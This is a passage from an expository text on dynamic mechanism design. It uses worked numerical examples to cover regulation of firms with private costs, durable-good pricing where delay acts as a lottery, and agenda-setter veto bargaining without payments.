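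The cumulative constraints would also allow type H's output to vary over time. Type L's rent depends only on the discounted total Q(H), so it is 12 whether type H produces 4 units in both periods or 6 units in period 1 and none in period 2. But value minus cost from type H is 24 under the constant plan and only 18 under the uneven one. Bunching production in one period lowers this amount because each additional unit in a period is worth less than the last.

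Randomising output would be wasteful for the same reason. In *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) use this fact and the averaging argument to derive the constant contract more quickly. Since no lottery beats the best fixed terms in one period, no pair of different terms beats repeating those fixed terms over two periods.

In the example, type H's output is 6 − 2ν/(1 − ν), where ν is the probability that a firm has low costs. This is close to the efficient 6 when low-cost firms are rare, but it falls to 2 when two firms in three have low costs and to zero when three in four do. At that share or above, the regulator offers only one contract, 8 units for a payment of 16, and a high-cost firm produces nothing in either period. The regulator gives up the high-cost firm's output to avoid paying rent to the more common low-cost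 type.

Many regulators would not treat the firm's profit as a pure loss. Caillaud and colleagues describe two common ways to model this. The regulator may give profit less weight than consumers' gains in social welfare, or it may give profit full weight but account for the cost of raising tax money to pay the firm. If profit has half the weight of consumers' gains in the example, each unit of rent lowers the regulator's objective by only 1/2, and type H's output rises from 4 to 5. If profit has full weight and raising money has no cost, rent does not reduce welfare, and type H produces the efficient 6. The regulator's objective affects how far it reduces output, but the reduction is the same in both periods.

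The regulator's choice of what to distort also depends on what it can observe. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm carries out one project of fixed size in each period, and the regulator observes the final cost but not the firm's effort to lower it. Under standard assumptions, the most efficient firm makes the efficient effort and all others make less. Weak incentives for the less efficient firms reduce the rents of the more efficient ones, just as a smaller output does in the example.

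### When the firm receives its rent

As in the repeated sale, only the discounted total of the payments matters, so the result does not determine when they are made. A type L firm must receive a discounted total of 36, with 24 for its costs and 12 in rent. The regulator could pay 24 in each period, 36 at the start, or 72 at the end.

| Payment to type L in period 1 | Payment in period 2 | Profit in period 1 | Profit in period 2 | Does the firm stay if it can leave? | Does it avoid a loss in both periods? |
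|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 20 | −16 | No | No |
| 28 | 16 | 12 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 40 | 0 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 72 | −16 | 56 | Yes | No |

If the firm may leave after period 1, the regulator can't pay too much in advance. The second payment must cover the cost of period 2, which is 16 for both types (8 units at 2 for type L, 4 units at 4 for type H). The first payment is then at most 28 for type L and at most 16 for type H. Paying 36 at the start would also let a type H firm report L, deliver 8 units at a cost of 32, and leave with a profit of 4. The regulator can still pay late, because a firm that is owed money has a reason to stay.

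A firm that cannot bear a loss in any period needs at least 16 in period 1 as well. Type H's total profit is zero, so it must break even in both periods, with payments of 16 and 16. Type L's payments can still range from 16 followed by 40 to 28 followed by 16.

Laffont and Martimort describe the timing as completely determined in this case, with type L earning the same rent in each period (8 in the example). This natural solution follows if honesty must be best in each period taken by itself, but the ban on losses alone does not imply it. Under the added requirement, the regulator must leave a type L firm at least 8 in each period, because the firm can make that much by acting as type H. After discounting, those amounts add up to the whole rent, 8 + 4 = 12, so only the schedule of 24 and 24 remains.

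### What commitment is for

Once the firm has reported H and delivered 4 units, the regulator knows that its unit cost is 4. The contract provides for another 4 units in period 2, although both sides know that 6 would be better. The two extra units are worth 10 and cost 8, so the parties could share a gain of 2.

The change causes a problem if a type L firm foresees it in period 1. The firm then expects to make 8 in the first period and 12 in the second by reporting H, for a discounted total of 8 + 6 = 14. The regulator must now leave it a rent of 14, instead of 12, to get it to report L.

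The regulator's payoff falls from 30 to 29.5. When the firm has type H, the larger output in period 2 adds 2, which is worth 1 at the start and 0.5 on average, because only half of firms have type H. When the firm has type L, the regulator pays 2 more in rent, which costs it 1 on average. If the firm did not foresee the change, the regulator would gain the 0.5 without paying the extra rent and would end up with 30.5. A regulator that cannot commit is therefore tempted to make the change, even though it loses 0.5 overall when firms expect it.

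The loss is modest here because the parties change only the high-cost firm's output, and a low-cost firm that was honest still gets what the regulator promised. The regulator could avoid the temptation altogether by not learning the firm's type in period 1. It would buy 6 units for 24 from either type in that period and offer the usual menu in period 2. Laffont and Martimort compare this with separating the types at once. In the example, the regulator earns 18 + 10 = 28 by waiting, which is less than the 29.5 it earns by separating them at once. Waiting would be better only if δ were above 2, which is possible when the second period is much longer than the first.

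A regulator with even less power to commit might also cut the pay of a firm that has revealed low costs, offering 16 for the 8 units in period 2 instead of the promised 24. Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, note this incentive to exploit what the firm reveals. The incentive, known as the ratchet effect, makes firms reluctant to reveal low costs.

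Regulators find it particularly hard to commit. As Caillaud and colleagues point out, one administration may be unable to bind the next. A long contract may also fail to cover unforeseen events, and the court or other body that enforces it must be neutral and able to observe what both parties observe. Even British regulatory contracts, which *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) describes as unusually long, typically lasted no more than five to seven years.

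Commitment matters less when the regulator can compare similar firms. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche study two firms whose costs never change and are correlated, so a low-cost firm expects the other to have low costs too. In the example, suppose two firms have the same cost with probability 4/5, and the regulator values their outputs separately. In period 1 the regulator asks for the efficient outputs. It pays 16 to a firm that reports L. A firm that reports H receives 30 if the other also reports H, and nothing if the other reports L. In period 2 the regulator knows both costs, so it buys the efficient outputs again and pays only what they cost.

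An honest type H firm expects to receive 24 in period 1, which covers its costs. A type L firm that reports H expects only 6, because the other firm probably has low costs and will report them. Production costs it 12, so it loses 6 in period 1. Continuing to pose as type H earns it 12 in period 2, which is worth 6 when discounted to period 1, so it gains nothing by lying. The regulator gets the full-information payoff of 37.5 from each firm, even though it uses everything it learns.

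Under this solution, a high-cost firm risks having to deliver 6 units for no pay, and it could lose more if the relationship is longer or the correlation is weaker. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche argue that large regulated firms with diversified shareholders can usually bear such risks. They find that when there is a limit on how much a firm can lose, a series of one-period contracts no longer achieves what a regulator with full commitment could, but a long-term contract still does, even if the parties can renegotiate it.

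### When the cost can change

In Baron and Besanko's 1984 model, the firm's cost can change. The firm knows its first-period cost, c₁, when it signs the contract, and it learns its second-period cost, c₂, at the start of period 2. It reports each cost when it learns it, and the regulator commits in advance to prices and payments that depend on the reports so far. The firm sells its output to consumers, so the regulator limits output by setting a price above cost. In the example, if consumers value an additional unit at 10 − q, a type H output of 4 corresponds to a price of 6, which is 2 above cost.

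The best first-period price is the same as in a one-period relationship. The best second-period price depends on how much the firm already knew about its later cost when it signed. Baron and Besanko capture this with their *informativeness measure*. Let F(c₂|c₁) be the probability that the second-period cost is at most c₂ when the first-period cost is c₁, and let f(c₂|c₁) be the corresponding density. The measure is

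−[∂F(c₂|c₁)/∂c₁]/f(c₂|c₁).

The measure is the increase in second-period cost per unit of a small increase in first-period cost. For example, if c₂ is φ times c₁ plus an independent random shock, the measure is φ. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, extend the idea to many periods and call it an impulse response, because it tracks how a change in the initial type affects later types.

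The second-period markup over cost is the first-period markup multiplied by this measure. If the cost never changes (φ = 1 with no shock), the measure is one and the markup is the same in both periods. If the two costs are independent, the measure is zero and the second-period price equals cost. When the costs are positively but imperfectly correlated, Caillaud and colleagues report that the second-period price lies between the efficient price and the one-period price. Raising the price slightly above cost reduces efficiency only a little, but it also reduces the advantage that a firm with a low first-period cost expects in period 2.

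Suppose the cost in the example is instead drawn independently each period, with equal odds of 2 or 4. Type H's output is still 4 in period 1, but a firm with a cost of 4 in period 2 now produces the efficient 6. The regulator must leave a firm with a cost of 2 in period 2 a profit of 12 so that it reports its cost truthfully. But no firm knows its second-period cost when it signs, so both types expect a second-period profit of 6, worth 3 at the start. The regulator can therefore pay every firm 3 less in period 1. The regulator earns 20 from the first period and the full-information 25 from the second, a discounted total of 32.5, compared with 30 when the cost is fixed.

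This works even if the firm does not promise to stay, because it can expect a profit in period 2. But a firm whose first-period cost is 4 starts with a loss of 3, so a firm that cannot bear losses would not sign. When the cost is fixed, the regulator cannot charge in advance for the second-period rent in this way, because a low-cost firm already knows it will receive the rent and a high-cost firm knows it will not.

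## Selling a durable good once: delay as a way to sort buyers

In the repeated sale, the buyer wanted a new unit every period. Someone buying a house or a machine wants only one, so the seller has to decide when to sell as well as what to charge. The economist Nancy Stokey showed in 1979 that if buyers differ only in how much they value the object, a seller who can commit to its prices earns more by keeping a single price than by lowering it over time. A falling price would sort buyers by delay, since those keenest to own the object would buy early at a high price and the others would wait for a lower one.

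### A late sale works like a lottery

The object is again worth nothing to the seller, and the buyer's value v is uniform between 0 and 1. This v is the total value of owning the object from the day she gets it. If she buys in period t at price p, her utility discounted to period 1 is δᵗ⁻¹(v − p). A lottery in period 1 that let her buy at p with probability δᵗ⁻¹, and otherwise left her without the object, would be worth the same to her and to the seller, who discounts the payment by the same factor. With δ = 1/2, a sale in period 2 is equivalent to a probability of 1/2 of a sale in period 1, and a sale in period 3 to a probability of 1/4.

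The averaging argument does not cover a durable object, but the equivalence between delay and lotteries can take its place. Let xₜ(r) be the probability that a buyer who reports r gets the object in period t. She gets it at most once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Her discounted probability of getting the object,

Q(r) = x₁(r) + δx₂(r) + δ²x₃(r) + …,

is therefore also between 0 and 1. As in the repeated sale, her utility is Q(r)v − S(r), where S(r) is the discounted total of her payments. A one-period mechanism that hands over the object with probability Q(r), for an average payment of S(r), gives every type the same utility from every report and earns the seller the same revenue. So no plan, however long, earns more than the static optimum of 1/4. The seller can earn that much by charging 1/2 in period 1 and never going lower. In the repeated sale it earned 1/4 in every period,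 but here it earns it only once.

### Now or never

The earlier proof that no one-period mechanism earns more than a price of 1/2 treated each mechanism as a random price. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, instead add up revenue over the buyer's possible values, which makes it easier to see when delay could raise revenue.

As before, the buyer's utility rises with her value at the rate Q(v). If the seller raises Q for values near v, it can collect more from buyers with those values, but it has to leave more rent to every buyer with a higher value. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and let f(v) be the density. Expected revenue is then

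∫ Q(v)[v f(v) − (1 − F(v))] dv,

less any utility that the seller leaves to a buyer with value zero. For uniform values the bracket is v − (1 − v), or 2v − 1. At a value of 0.4, for instance, it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, because the extra rent to higher types outweighs the extra payment.

Revenue is linear in Q, so the seller sets Q as low as possible where the bracket is negative and as high as possible where it is positive. With uniform values, Q = 0 for values below 1/2 and Q = 1 for values above it. A buyer who got the object in period 2 would have Q = δ, so the best mechanism sells to no one in period 2.

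With other distributions the bracket may change sign several times. The seller then can't set Q to 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, because Q must never fall as v rises. In Riley and Zeckhauser's proof, the seller first lowers Q over each range of values where the bracket is negative, to its level at the bottom of the range, and raises Q over each range where the bracket is positive, to its level at the top. Q is then a step function. Each step with a height between 0 and 1 contributes its height times the total of the bracket over the values on that step. If the total is positive, the seller gains by raising the step to the height of the next one, or to 1 if it is the highest. If the total is negative, the seller gains by lowering it to the step below. Repeating this leaves a single jump from 0 to 1, so the seller sells at once to every buyer above some cutoff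 and never sells to anyone else.

*Screening Frontiers* (Yang 2026) explains the one-good result through the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a percentage change in price. A lottery lowers every buyer's willingness to pay by the same percentage, so it makes the product less valuable without making demand more elastic. Delay has the same effect. With δ = 1/2, buyers' willingness to pay today for delivery next period is uniform between 0 and 1/2. The seller's best price is then 1/4, which earns 1/8 and leaves the buyer an average rent of 1/16. Revenue and rent are both half of what they are with immediate delivery, so delay destroys value without reducing the buyer's share of what remains.

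### A price cut in period 2

Suppose δ is 1/2 and the seller commits to a price of 1/4 in period 2. If the first price is p, a buyer with value c is indifferent between buying now and waiting when c − p = (c − 1/4)/2, which gives c = 2p − 1/4. Buyers above c buy at once, and those between 1/4 and c wait. Revenue is

p(1 − c) + (1/2)(1/4)(c − 1/4),

which is largest at p = 0.375, where c is 1/2. The seller earns 0.1875 from early sales and 0.03125 from late ones, for a total of 0.21875. Holding the price at 1/2 would earn 0.25.

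The same buyers buy in period 1 under both plans, but they pay 0.125 less if a price cut is coming. The seller loses 0.0625 on these sales and earns only half of that back from the late sales. If the seller kept the first price at 1/2 and still cut it to 1/4, only buyers with values above 3/4 would buy at once, and revenue would be even lower, at 0.1875.

Deb (2014), in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values*, calls Stokey's result surprising because the seller could delay the price cut so long that few buyers would wait for it. The table shows what happens when the seller delays the cut and charges the optimal first price until then.

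| When the price falls to 1/4 | Best first price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0.375 | 0.2188 |
| Period 3 | 0.438 | 0.2344 |
| Period 5 | 0.484 | 0.2461 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A later price cut does less harm, but it also brings in less revenue. A cut in period t is equivalent to a lottery that sets the price at 1/4 with probability δᵗ⁻¹ and at 1/2 otherwise. Since 1/4 is the worse price, the seller always prefers to lower its probability by delaying the cut, and no delay makes the cut profitable.

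### Refusing to haggle

Riley and Zeckhauser apply the cutoff proof to a seller who meets buyers one at a time and may bargain with each. For example, the seller could name a high price and, if the buyer refuses, either offer a lower one or end the conversation, with odds announced in advance. An eager buyer would accept the high price to avoid losing the object, while a less eager one would take the risk. The risk of losing the object plays the same role as the wait in a delayed price cut, and the scheme fails for the same reason, because the chance of a better offer encourages buyers to refuse the high price. The seller does best to quote one price and turn away any buyer who refuses it.

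The seller charges more when other buyers are still to come, because selling now means giving up the profit it expects from them. With uniform values and a cost of 0.01 to bring in each new buyer, the best price is 0.5 for the last buyer and 0.62 for the one before, and it approaches 0.9 as the number of remaining buyers grows. Under this scheme, each buyer gets only one offer. If there are few buyers and calling them back costs little, the seller may gain from returning to an earlier buyer with a lower price. A buyer who refuses the first offer then risks losing the object to someone else.

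All of this depends on commitment. Buyers who expect a lower price after a refusal will wait for it, which in the extreme case of the Coase conjecture leaves the seller with no market power. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest, with only anecdotal evidence, that this is why large stores with reputations to protect tend to have fixed prices, while the owner of an antique shop on a back road haggles.

### When delay pays

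A constant production cost does not change the result, because delaying a sale discounts the cost along with the value, but a falling cost does. Suppose the object costs 0.2 to make in period 1 and nothing in period 2, with δ = 1/2. A constant price of 0.6 yields a profit of 0.16. If the seller lowers the price to 0.5 in period 2, buyers with values above 0.7 still buy at once, those with values between 0.5 and 0.7 wait, and profit rises to 0.17. With uniform values, any fall in cost justifies some delay, and the best price in each period is the one-period price for that period's cost.

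If the buyer's value can change, the price may rise over time. In Deb's model, a shock arrives at a random moment and replaces the buyer's value with a new, independent draw. The seller sees neither the shock nor the new value. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to charge a low introductory price at the very start and a constant higher price from then on. For example, suppose there are two periods, the product is a film that the buyer will watch once, δ is 1/2, and a buyer who has not bought it in period 1 draws a new uniform value in period 2. She may wait in the hope that she will want it more, and a higher second price makes waiting less attractive. Charging 0.54 and then 0.64 earns about 0.297, slightly more than the 0.294 from the best constant price.

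If each new group of buyers has the same distribution of values, a committed seller has no reason to vary the price, because the cutoff proof applies to each group separately and the same price is best for all of them. Conlisk, Gerstner and Sobel (1984), in *Cyclic Pricing by a Durable Goods Monopolist*, find that a seller facing a new group each period holds occasional sales to the low-value buyers who have accumulated, but their seller sets prices as it goes along rather than committing to them in advance. A committed seller can earn more by cutting the price if later arrivals value the object less. Suppose a second buyer arrives in period 2 with a value uniform between 0 and 1/2, the seller has an object for each buyer, and δ is 1/2. The best constant price is 0.375, which earns 0.281. Charging about 0.42 and then 0.33 earns 0.292, even though the original buyer sometimes waits for the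 lower price.

Differences in patience matter because they make delay lower some buyers' values by a larger percentage than others'. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 3 with equal chances, and all prices are in period-1 money. Selling only at 3 earns the seller 1.5 on average. If a low-value buyer keeps 90 per cent of her value when she waits and a high-value buyer keeps only 30 per cent, both value late delivery at 0.9. The seller can then offer late delivery at 0.9 while the high-value buyer still pays 3 now, which raises average revenue to 1.95. If both keep half of their value, the high-value buyer would gain 1 by taking late delivery at 0.5, so the seller has to lower the first price to 2 and earns only 1.25. In this example, offering late delivery raises the seller's revenue only if the share of value the low-value buyer keeps is more than 1.5 times the share the high-value buyer keeps.

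Yang (2021), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, proves a general version. Delay never raises the seller's profit if buyers with higher values also tend to be more patient, but it can if they tend to be less patient. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) studies a related case, in which people who value a service more also lose more from each hour of waiting. A provider that sells priority service and gives away regular service can then earn more by making the regular service slower. Landsberger and Meilijson (1985) show that delay can also raise profit when all buyers are equally patient but less patient than the seller.

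The proof also assumes that the buyer's utility is linear in money. Riley and Zeckhauser point out that a fixed price is no longer best when buyers are risk-averse. The seller can invite bids and accept higher ones with higher probability, and a very risk-averse buyer will bid close to her value to avoid losing the object. The concave utility that makes a buyer risk-averse can also make delay profitable. If a purchase gives the buyer a utility of √(v − p) and δ is 1/2, she would rather have slightly more than a quarter of a given gain now than all of it next period. With linear utility, she would need more than half. Charging 0.52 and then 0.39 earns the seller about 0.261, more than the 0.25 from a constant price.

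### Two products

Rochet and Thanassoulis (2019), in *Intertemporal price discrimination with two products*, show that a seller of two goods can profit from delay even when everyone is equally patient. In their example of a pay-TV company, some customers care mostly about films, while others care more about sports and less about films, and value the whole package most.

Suppose half the customers are film fans, who value the film channels at 8 and the sports channels at 2. The other half are sports fans, who value them at 5 and 7. If the company sells everything at once, it can charge 10 for the package and sell it to everyone, or charge 8 for the film channels alone and 12 for the package. Either way it earns an average of 10 per customer, but under the second option the film fans go without sports channels that they would pay 2 for.

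The company can do better by selling the sports channels to the film fans later. It offers the full package now for 12, or films now for 8 with sports added later for another 2, paid when they are added. Discounting makes that later date worth 60 per cent as much as today. A film fan takes the second offer, and the company receives 8 + 1.2 = 9.2. A sports fan who took it would lose 3 on the films and gain 0.6 × 5 = 3 on the late sports channels, so she has no reason to switch from the full package. The company earns 10.6 per customer on average.

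The delay works because film fans keep 92 per cent of the package's value, while sports fans keep only 77 per cent. Rochet and Thanassoulis find that with two types of customer, delay is optimal only if the customers who value the package most are numerous enough. In the example, sports fans must make up more than two-sevenths of customers. Otherwise the company earns more by selling everyone the package for 10.

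Delay is still equivalent to a lottery in this case. A 60 per cent chance of getting the sports channels at once would serve the company just as well, so the long-term plan still cannot beat the static optimum. But with two goods the static optimum may include lotteries, and a seller who would find a lottery awkward to run can use delay instead.

In *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, Tokarski (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a designer who wants to maximise welfare, such as a public clinic with too few appointments. Queuing at the door is about equally unpleasant for everyone, but a long waiting list is worst for the patients who most need treatment. If the clinic offers one kind of appointment, it should never use delay, because fees or queues could allocate the same appointments and leave patients better off. If it offers two kinds of treatment, delaying one can raise welfare by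 steering patients towards the right treatment. This is more likely when patients who value one treatment highly also tend to value the other.

### Quality and quantity

A seller can also sort buyers by offering a worse version of a product or a smaller package. If a product of quality q, between 0 and 1, is worth qv to the buyer, offering it is like selling the best version with probability q. *When is Inducing Self-Selection Sub-optimal for a Monopolist*, a note by Stephen Salant, shows that Stokey's result also holds for quality and quantity under suitable assumptions about curvature. For example, if the cost of quality is zero or proportional to q, profit is linear in q and the seller offers only the best version.

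The result can fail when each improvement in quality costs more than the last. Suppose quality q costs q²/2 and values are uniform between 0 and 1. The seller chooses q for each value to maximise q(2v − 1) − q²/2, which gives q = 2v − 1 for values above 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.6 gets a quality of 0.2, and one with a value of 0.9 gets 0.8. The seller earns about 0.083 from this menu, compared with 0.074 from the best single version, which has a quality of 2/3 and a price of 4/9. Halving the quality cuts the cost by three quarters, whereas a delay that halves the value only halves the discounted cost. The regulator in the earlier example similarly offered a menu because each additional unit of output was worth less than the one before.

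Rising costs of this kind do not guarantee a menu, as Salant's note also shows. Suppose again that half the buyers value the good at 1 and half at 3. For each unit of quality the seller offers low-value buyers, it earns 1 from each of them but must charge each high-value buyer 2 less. It therefore sells only to high-value buyers, even if the inferior version costs nothing to make. If three buyers in four have the low value, the seller gains 3 from low-value buyers for every 2 it loses on high-value buyers. With a cost of q²/2, it is then profitable to offer low-value buyers a version of quality 1/3.

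## An agenda-setter facing a veto player, without payments

The seller and the regulator could always adjust a payment to give an agent a reason to report its type truthfully. A legislature usually can't pay a president to sign a bill, and a search committee can't pay its organisation to approve a candidate. Such a designer can separate types only through the choice of policies and their timing. The averaging argument still puts an upper limit on what the designer can achieve, but repeating the best fixed menu of policies may not reach that limit.

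### Policies in place of prices

Suppose that a policy between 0 and 1, such as a level of spending, is in force in each period. The designer is an *agenda-setter*, who proposes policies and most prefers policy 1. The agent is a *veto player*, who can block a proposal and keep the status quo, policy 0. She has *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that she likes one policy v, her ideal point, best and likes other policies less the further they are from v in either direction. Her ideal point is her type, which never changes and which only she knows.

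Every buyer wants a lower price, but a veto player with single-peaked preferences and an ideal point of 0.6 finds 0.2 too low and 1 too high. This lets the agenda-setter do things that a seller cannot.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) uses an example with two types and linear utilities. The agenda-setter's utility from policy a is a, and the veto player's is v − |v − a|. Her utility is 0 at the status quo, a = 0, rises to v at her ideal point, and falls back to 0 at 2v, so 2v is the highest policy she will accept. The ideal point is 0.4 for the low type and 0.6 for the high type, and the veto player is the high type with probability 0.8. Both players have the same discount factor. The payoffs below are per-period averages, calculated as discounted totals divided by the sum of the discount weights.

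An agenda-setter who knew the type would propose policy 1 to the high type, who gets 0.2 from it, and policy 0.8 to the low type, who gets nothing from it. The agenda-setter would earn 0.96 on average. But the high type would claim to be the low type, because she gets 0.4 from policy 0.8.

### The best menu

If the agenda-setter proposes a single permanent policy, it can choose 0.8, which both types accept, or 1, which only the high type accepts. Its expected payoff is 0.8 either way.

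The agenda-setter can also offer a *menu*, a set of policies from which the veto player picks one or keeps the status quo. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) point out in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that a bill authorising spending of at most x is a menu, because it lets the executive choose any level up to x. Without lotteries, a menu can reproduce any one-period direct mechanism, because each report leads to a single policy, which the veto player could instead choose directly.

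The best menu in the example contains policies 0.2 and 1. The high type is indifferent between them, since both are 0.4 away from her ideal point, and we can assume she chooses 1. (Replacing 0.2 with a slightly lower policy would make her strictly prefer 1.) The low type gets 0.2 from policy 0.2 and −0.2 from policy 1, so she chooses policy 0.2. The agenda-setter earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

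In the sale, the seller left a rent to high-value buyers to stop them from posing as low-value ones. Here the low type gains from the menu instead. The high type gets 0.2, as she would if the agenda-setter knew her type. The low type would get nothing if her type were known, but now she also gets 0.2, because the agenda-setter has to give her a policy that is too low to tempt the high type. The agenda-setter would take this gain from her if it could charge her a payment.

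### Delay and variation

Delay can help the agenda-setter separate the types. Suppose the low type gets policy 0.8 instead of 0.2, after a delay that halves its value, with the status quo in force until then. She is just willing to accept, since 0.8 gives her no gain over the status quo whenever it arrives. The high type would get 0.2, half of 0.4, by claiming to be low, and she gets the same from policy 1 at once. The agenda-setter's utility from the low type doubles to 0.4, and its expected payoff rises to 0.88.

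The agenda-setter can do better still by varying the low type's policy over time. The high type is indifferent between 0.2 and 1, so mixing policy 1 into the low type's plan does not tempt the high type to lie. It does lower the low type's utility, but she accepts as long as her utility is at least 0, and a constant policy of 0.2 gives her 0.2. If the plan sets policy 1 for half of the discounted time and 0.2 for the other half, her utility is ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 0.2 = 0, so she still accepts. The agenda-setter now gets 0.6 from her, which raises the expected payoff to 0.92.

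| What the low type gets | Low type's utility | High type's utility if she claims to be low | Agenda-setter's utility from the low type | Agenda-setter's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 after a delay worth a factor of ½ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 1 for half the discounted time, 0.2 for the rest | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
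| 0.8 throughout | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 if the high type were honest |

In each of the first four rows, the high type gets policy 1 throughout and a utility of 0.2. She is willing to accept, and she gains nothing by claiming to be low. The low type never wants to claim to be high, because policy 1 throughout would give her −0.2. Only the last row violates a constraint.

No mechanism earns more than 0.92. To see this, let H(a) and L(a) be the high and low types' utilities from policy a. For every policy between 0 and 1,

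a ≤ 3H(a) − 2L(a),

with equality at policy 1 and at every policy up to 0.4. Let U be the high type's utility when she is honest. Averaged over the low type's plan, H can be at most U, or the high type would lie, and L must be at least 0, or the low type would veto the plan. The agenda-setter therefore gets at most 3U from the low type. From the high type it gets at most 1, and also at most 1.2 − U, because H(a) is never more than 1.2 − a. If U is 0.2 or less, its expected payoff is at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 3U, which is no more than 0.92. If U is above 0.2, the payoff is at most 0.8(1.2 − U) + 0.2 × 3U = 0.96 − 0.2U, which is below 0.92.

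Varying the policy over time also helps when the high type is too rare for a menu with two policies to be worthwhile. If the types are equally likely, the menu of 0.2 and 1 earns only 0.6, and the agenda-setter would rather propose 0.8 to everyone. With variation, it can give the low type policy 1 for two-thirds of the discounted time and 0.4 for the rest. The low type is again indifferent between accepting and vetoing, and the agenda-setter gets 0.8 from her on average. The high type would get about 0.267 from this plan, so the agenda-setter must offer her 0.933 instead of 1. It earns 0.867, compared with 0.8 from the best menu.

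### A sequence in place of a coin toss

The plan that earns 0.92 has a one-period counterpart, in which the agenda-setter gives a low type a coin toss between policy 1 and policy 0.2. The averaging argument therefore holds, and the long-term plan earns exactly what the best one-period lottery earns. That is more than the 0.84 earned by repeating the best one-period menu without lotteries forever. This difference did not arise in the sale, because no lottery could beat the best price. Without payments, the right benchmark for a long relationship is the static optimum with lotteries included. Ali and colleagues stress the same point in the slides for their paper.

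The agenda-setter doesn't need to toss a coin if there are enough periods. Suppose δ is 1/2 and the relationship never ends. The first period then carries half of the total discount weight, and all later periods together carry the other half. Setting policy 1 in the first period and 0.2 in every later period therefore replaces the coin toss exactly. If the types are equally likely, the best plan for the low type is also simple to implement. She gets policy 1 in odd periods, which carry two-thirds of the weight, and 0.4 in even periods.

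The order of the policies matters if the veto player can end the arrangement in any period and return to the status quo for good. When policy 1 comes first, the low type loses 0.2 in period 1 and gains 0.2 in every later period, so she is just willing to start and then gains by continuing. When policy 0.2 comes first, she benefits for one period and then faces policy 1 forever, so she vetoes it. The agenda-setter then gets only 0.1 from her, and its expected payoff is 0.82, which is less than it gets from the simple menu.

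When policy 1 comes first, the plan depends on commitment in two ways. The agenda-setter must keep its promise to move down to 0.2 after period 1, although it would prefer to stay at 1. It must also refuse to offer 0.2 to a low type who has vetoed policy 1. Otherwise she would veto policy 1 and still get 0.2 in later periods.

Under these rules, the sequence can work even when a real coin toss would not. Kartik and colleagues distinguish a veto player who must accept or reject a lottery as a whole from one who can wait for the outcome and then veto it. In a single period, a low type who can wait would veto policy 1 whenever it came up. Over many periods, she accepts policy 1 because she would lose the better policy that follows if she vetoed it.

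With other discount factors, the agenda-setter has to choose the periods more carefully. If δ is 0.9, the first six periods and period 12 together carry 49.99 per cent of the total weight. The agenda-setter can use policy 1 in those periods and in a few much later ones to bring the total to half. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the dispensability of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, show that such sequences can replace coin tosses in repeated games when players are patient. With impatient players this can be impossible. If δ is 0.3, the first period alone carries 70 per cent of the weight, so no choice of periods adds up to half, and the agenda-setter needs an actual lottery to reach 0.92.

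The agenda-setter also needs a lottery if an accepted policy has to stay in force for good, as in the negotiations that Ali and colleagues study. Delay works like a lottery, as in the sale of a durable good, but it can mix a policy only with the status quo, not with another policy. Without lotteries, the agenda-setter can get at most 0.88 in the example, by offering the low type 0.8 later, provided that some period gives the right delay. The static optimum is still an upper limit. Ali and colleagues prove this for any preferences, as long as both sides maximise expected discounted utility with the same discount factor.

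*Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024), by contrast, allows payments. An agenda-setter proposes a level of a public good and a contribution from each member of a group, and needs the votes of only some of them. Each member's value for the good is private and fixed, all have the same discount factor, and the agenda-setter has full commitment. The best long-term plan repeats the one-period solution. Randomising the level of the public good would gain the agenda-setter nothing, just as randomising output gained the regulator nothing, so there is no lottery to imitate by varying the policy over time.

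Valvassori Bolgè's result assumes that a rejected proposal always leads to the same fallback. In many legislatures, however, the fallback is the previous year's policy. A low type who has been given 0.2 could then keep it by vetoing a move to 1, whereas with the fixed fallback her veto would return the policy to 0. The agenda-setter's choice in one period then changes the participation constraint in the next, so the periods are no longer identical. Valvassori Bolgè leaves this problem open, because it is unclear which constraints would bind and whose votes the agenda-setter should seek.

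### When variation costs too much

With linear utilities, the veto player does not mind moving between policies on the same side of her ideal point. Most models assume instead that each further step away from the ideal point hurts more than the last. A common choice is *quadratic loss*, where her disutility is the squared distance between the policy and her ideal point. Measured from the status quo, her utility from policy a is then 2va − a². If a plan has an average policy of m and a variance of s, it gives her

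2vm − m² − s.

Every type loses the same amount, s, from variation. Kartik and colleagues use the fact that variance is therefore equivalent to a payment that the veto player makes and nobody receives. The agenda-setter can still use variance to make a plan less attractive to her, but gains nothing directly from her loss.

In the two-type example, quadratic loss reduces the low type's utility at policy 0.2 from 0.2 to 0.12. The agenda-setter can therefore give her policy 1 for only three-eighths of the discounted time, and earns 0.90 instead of 0.92. If the agenda-setter has quadratic loss too, variation in policy hurts both sides. Let its utility be 1 − (1 − a)², which is again 0 at the status quo and 1 at policy 1. Its best menu is then policy 0.8 for both types, which earns 0.96. The best plan with variation gives the high type about 0.83, lets the low type's policy fluctuate slightly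 around 0.77, and earns 0.961.

| Agenda-setter's utility | Veto player's utility | Best menu | Best plan with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Linear | Quadratic loss | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Quadratic loss | Quadratic loss | 0.960 | 0.961 |

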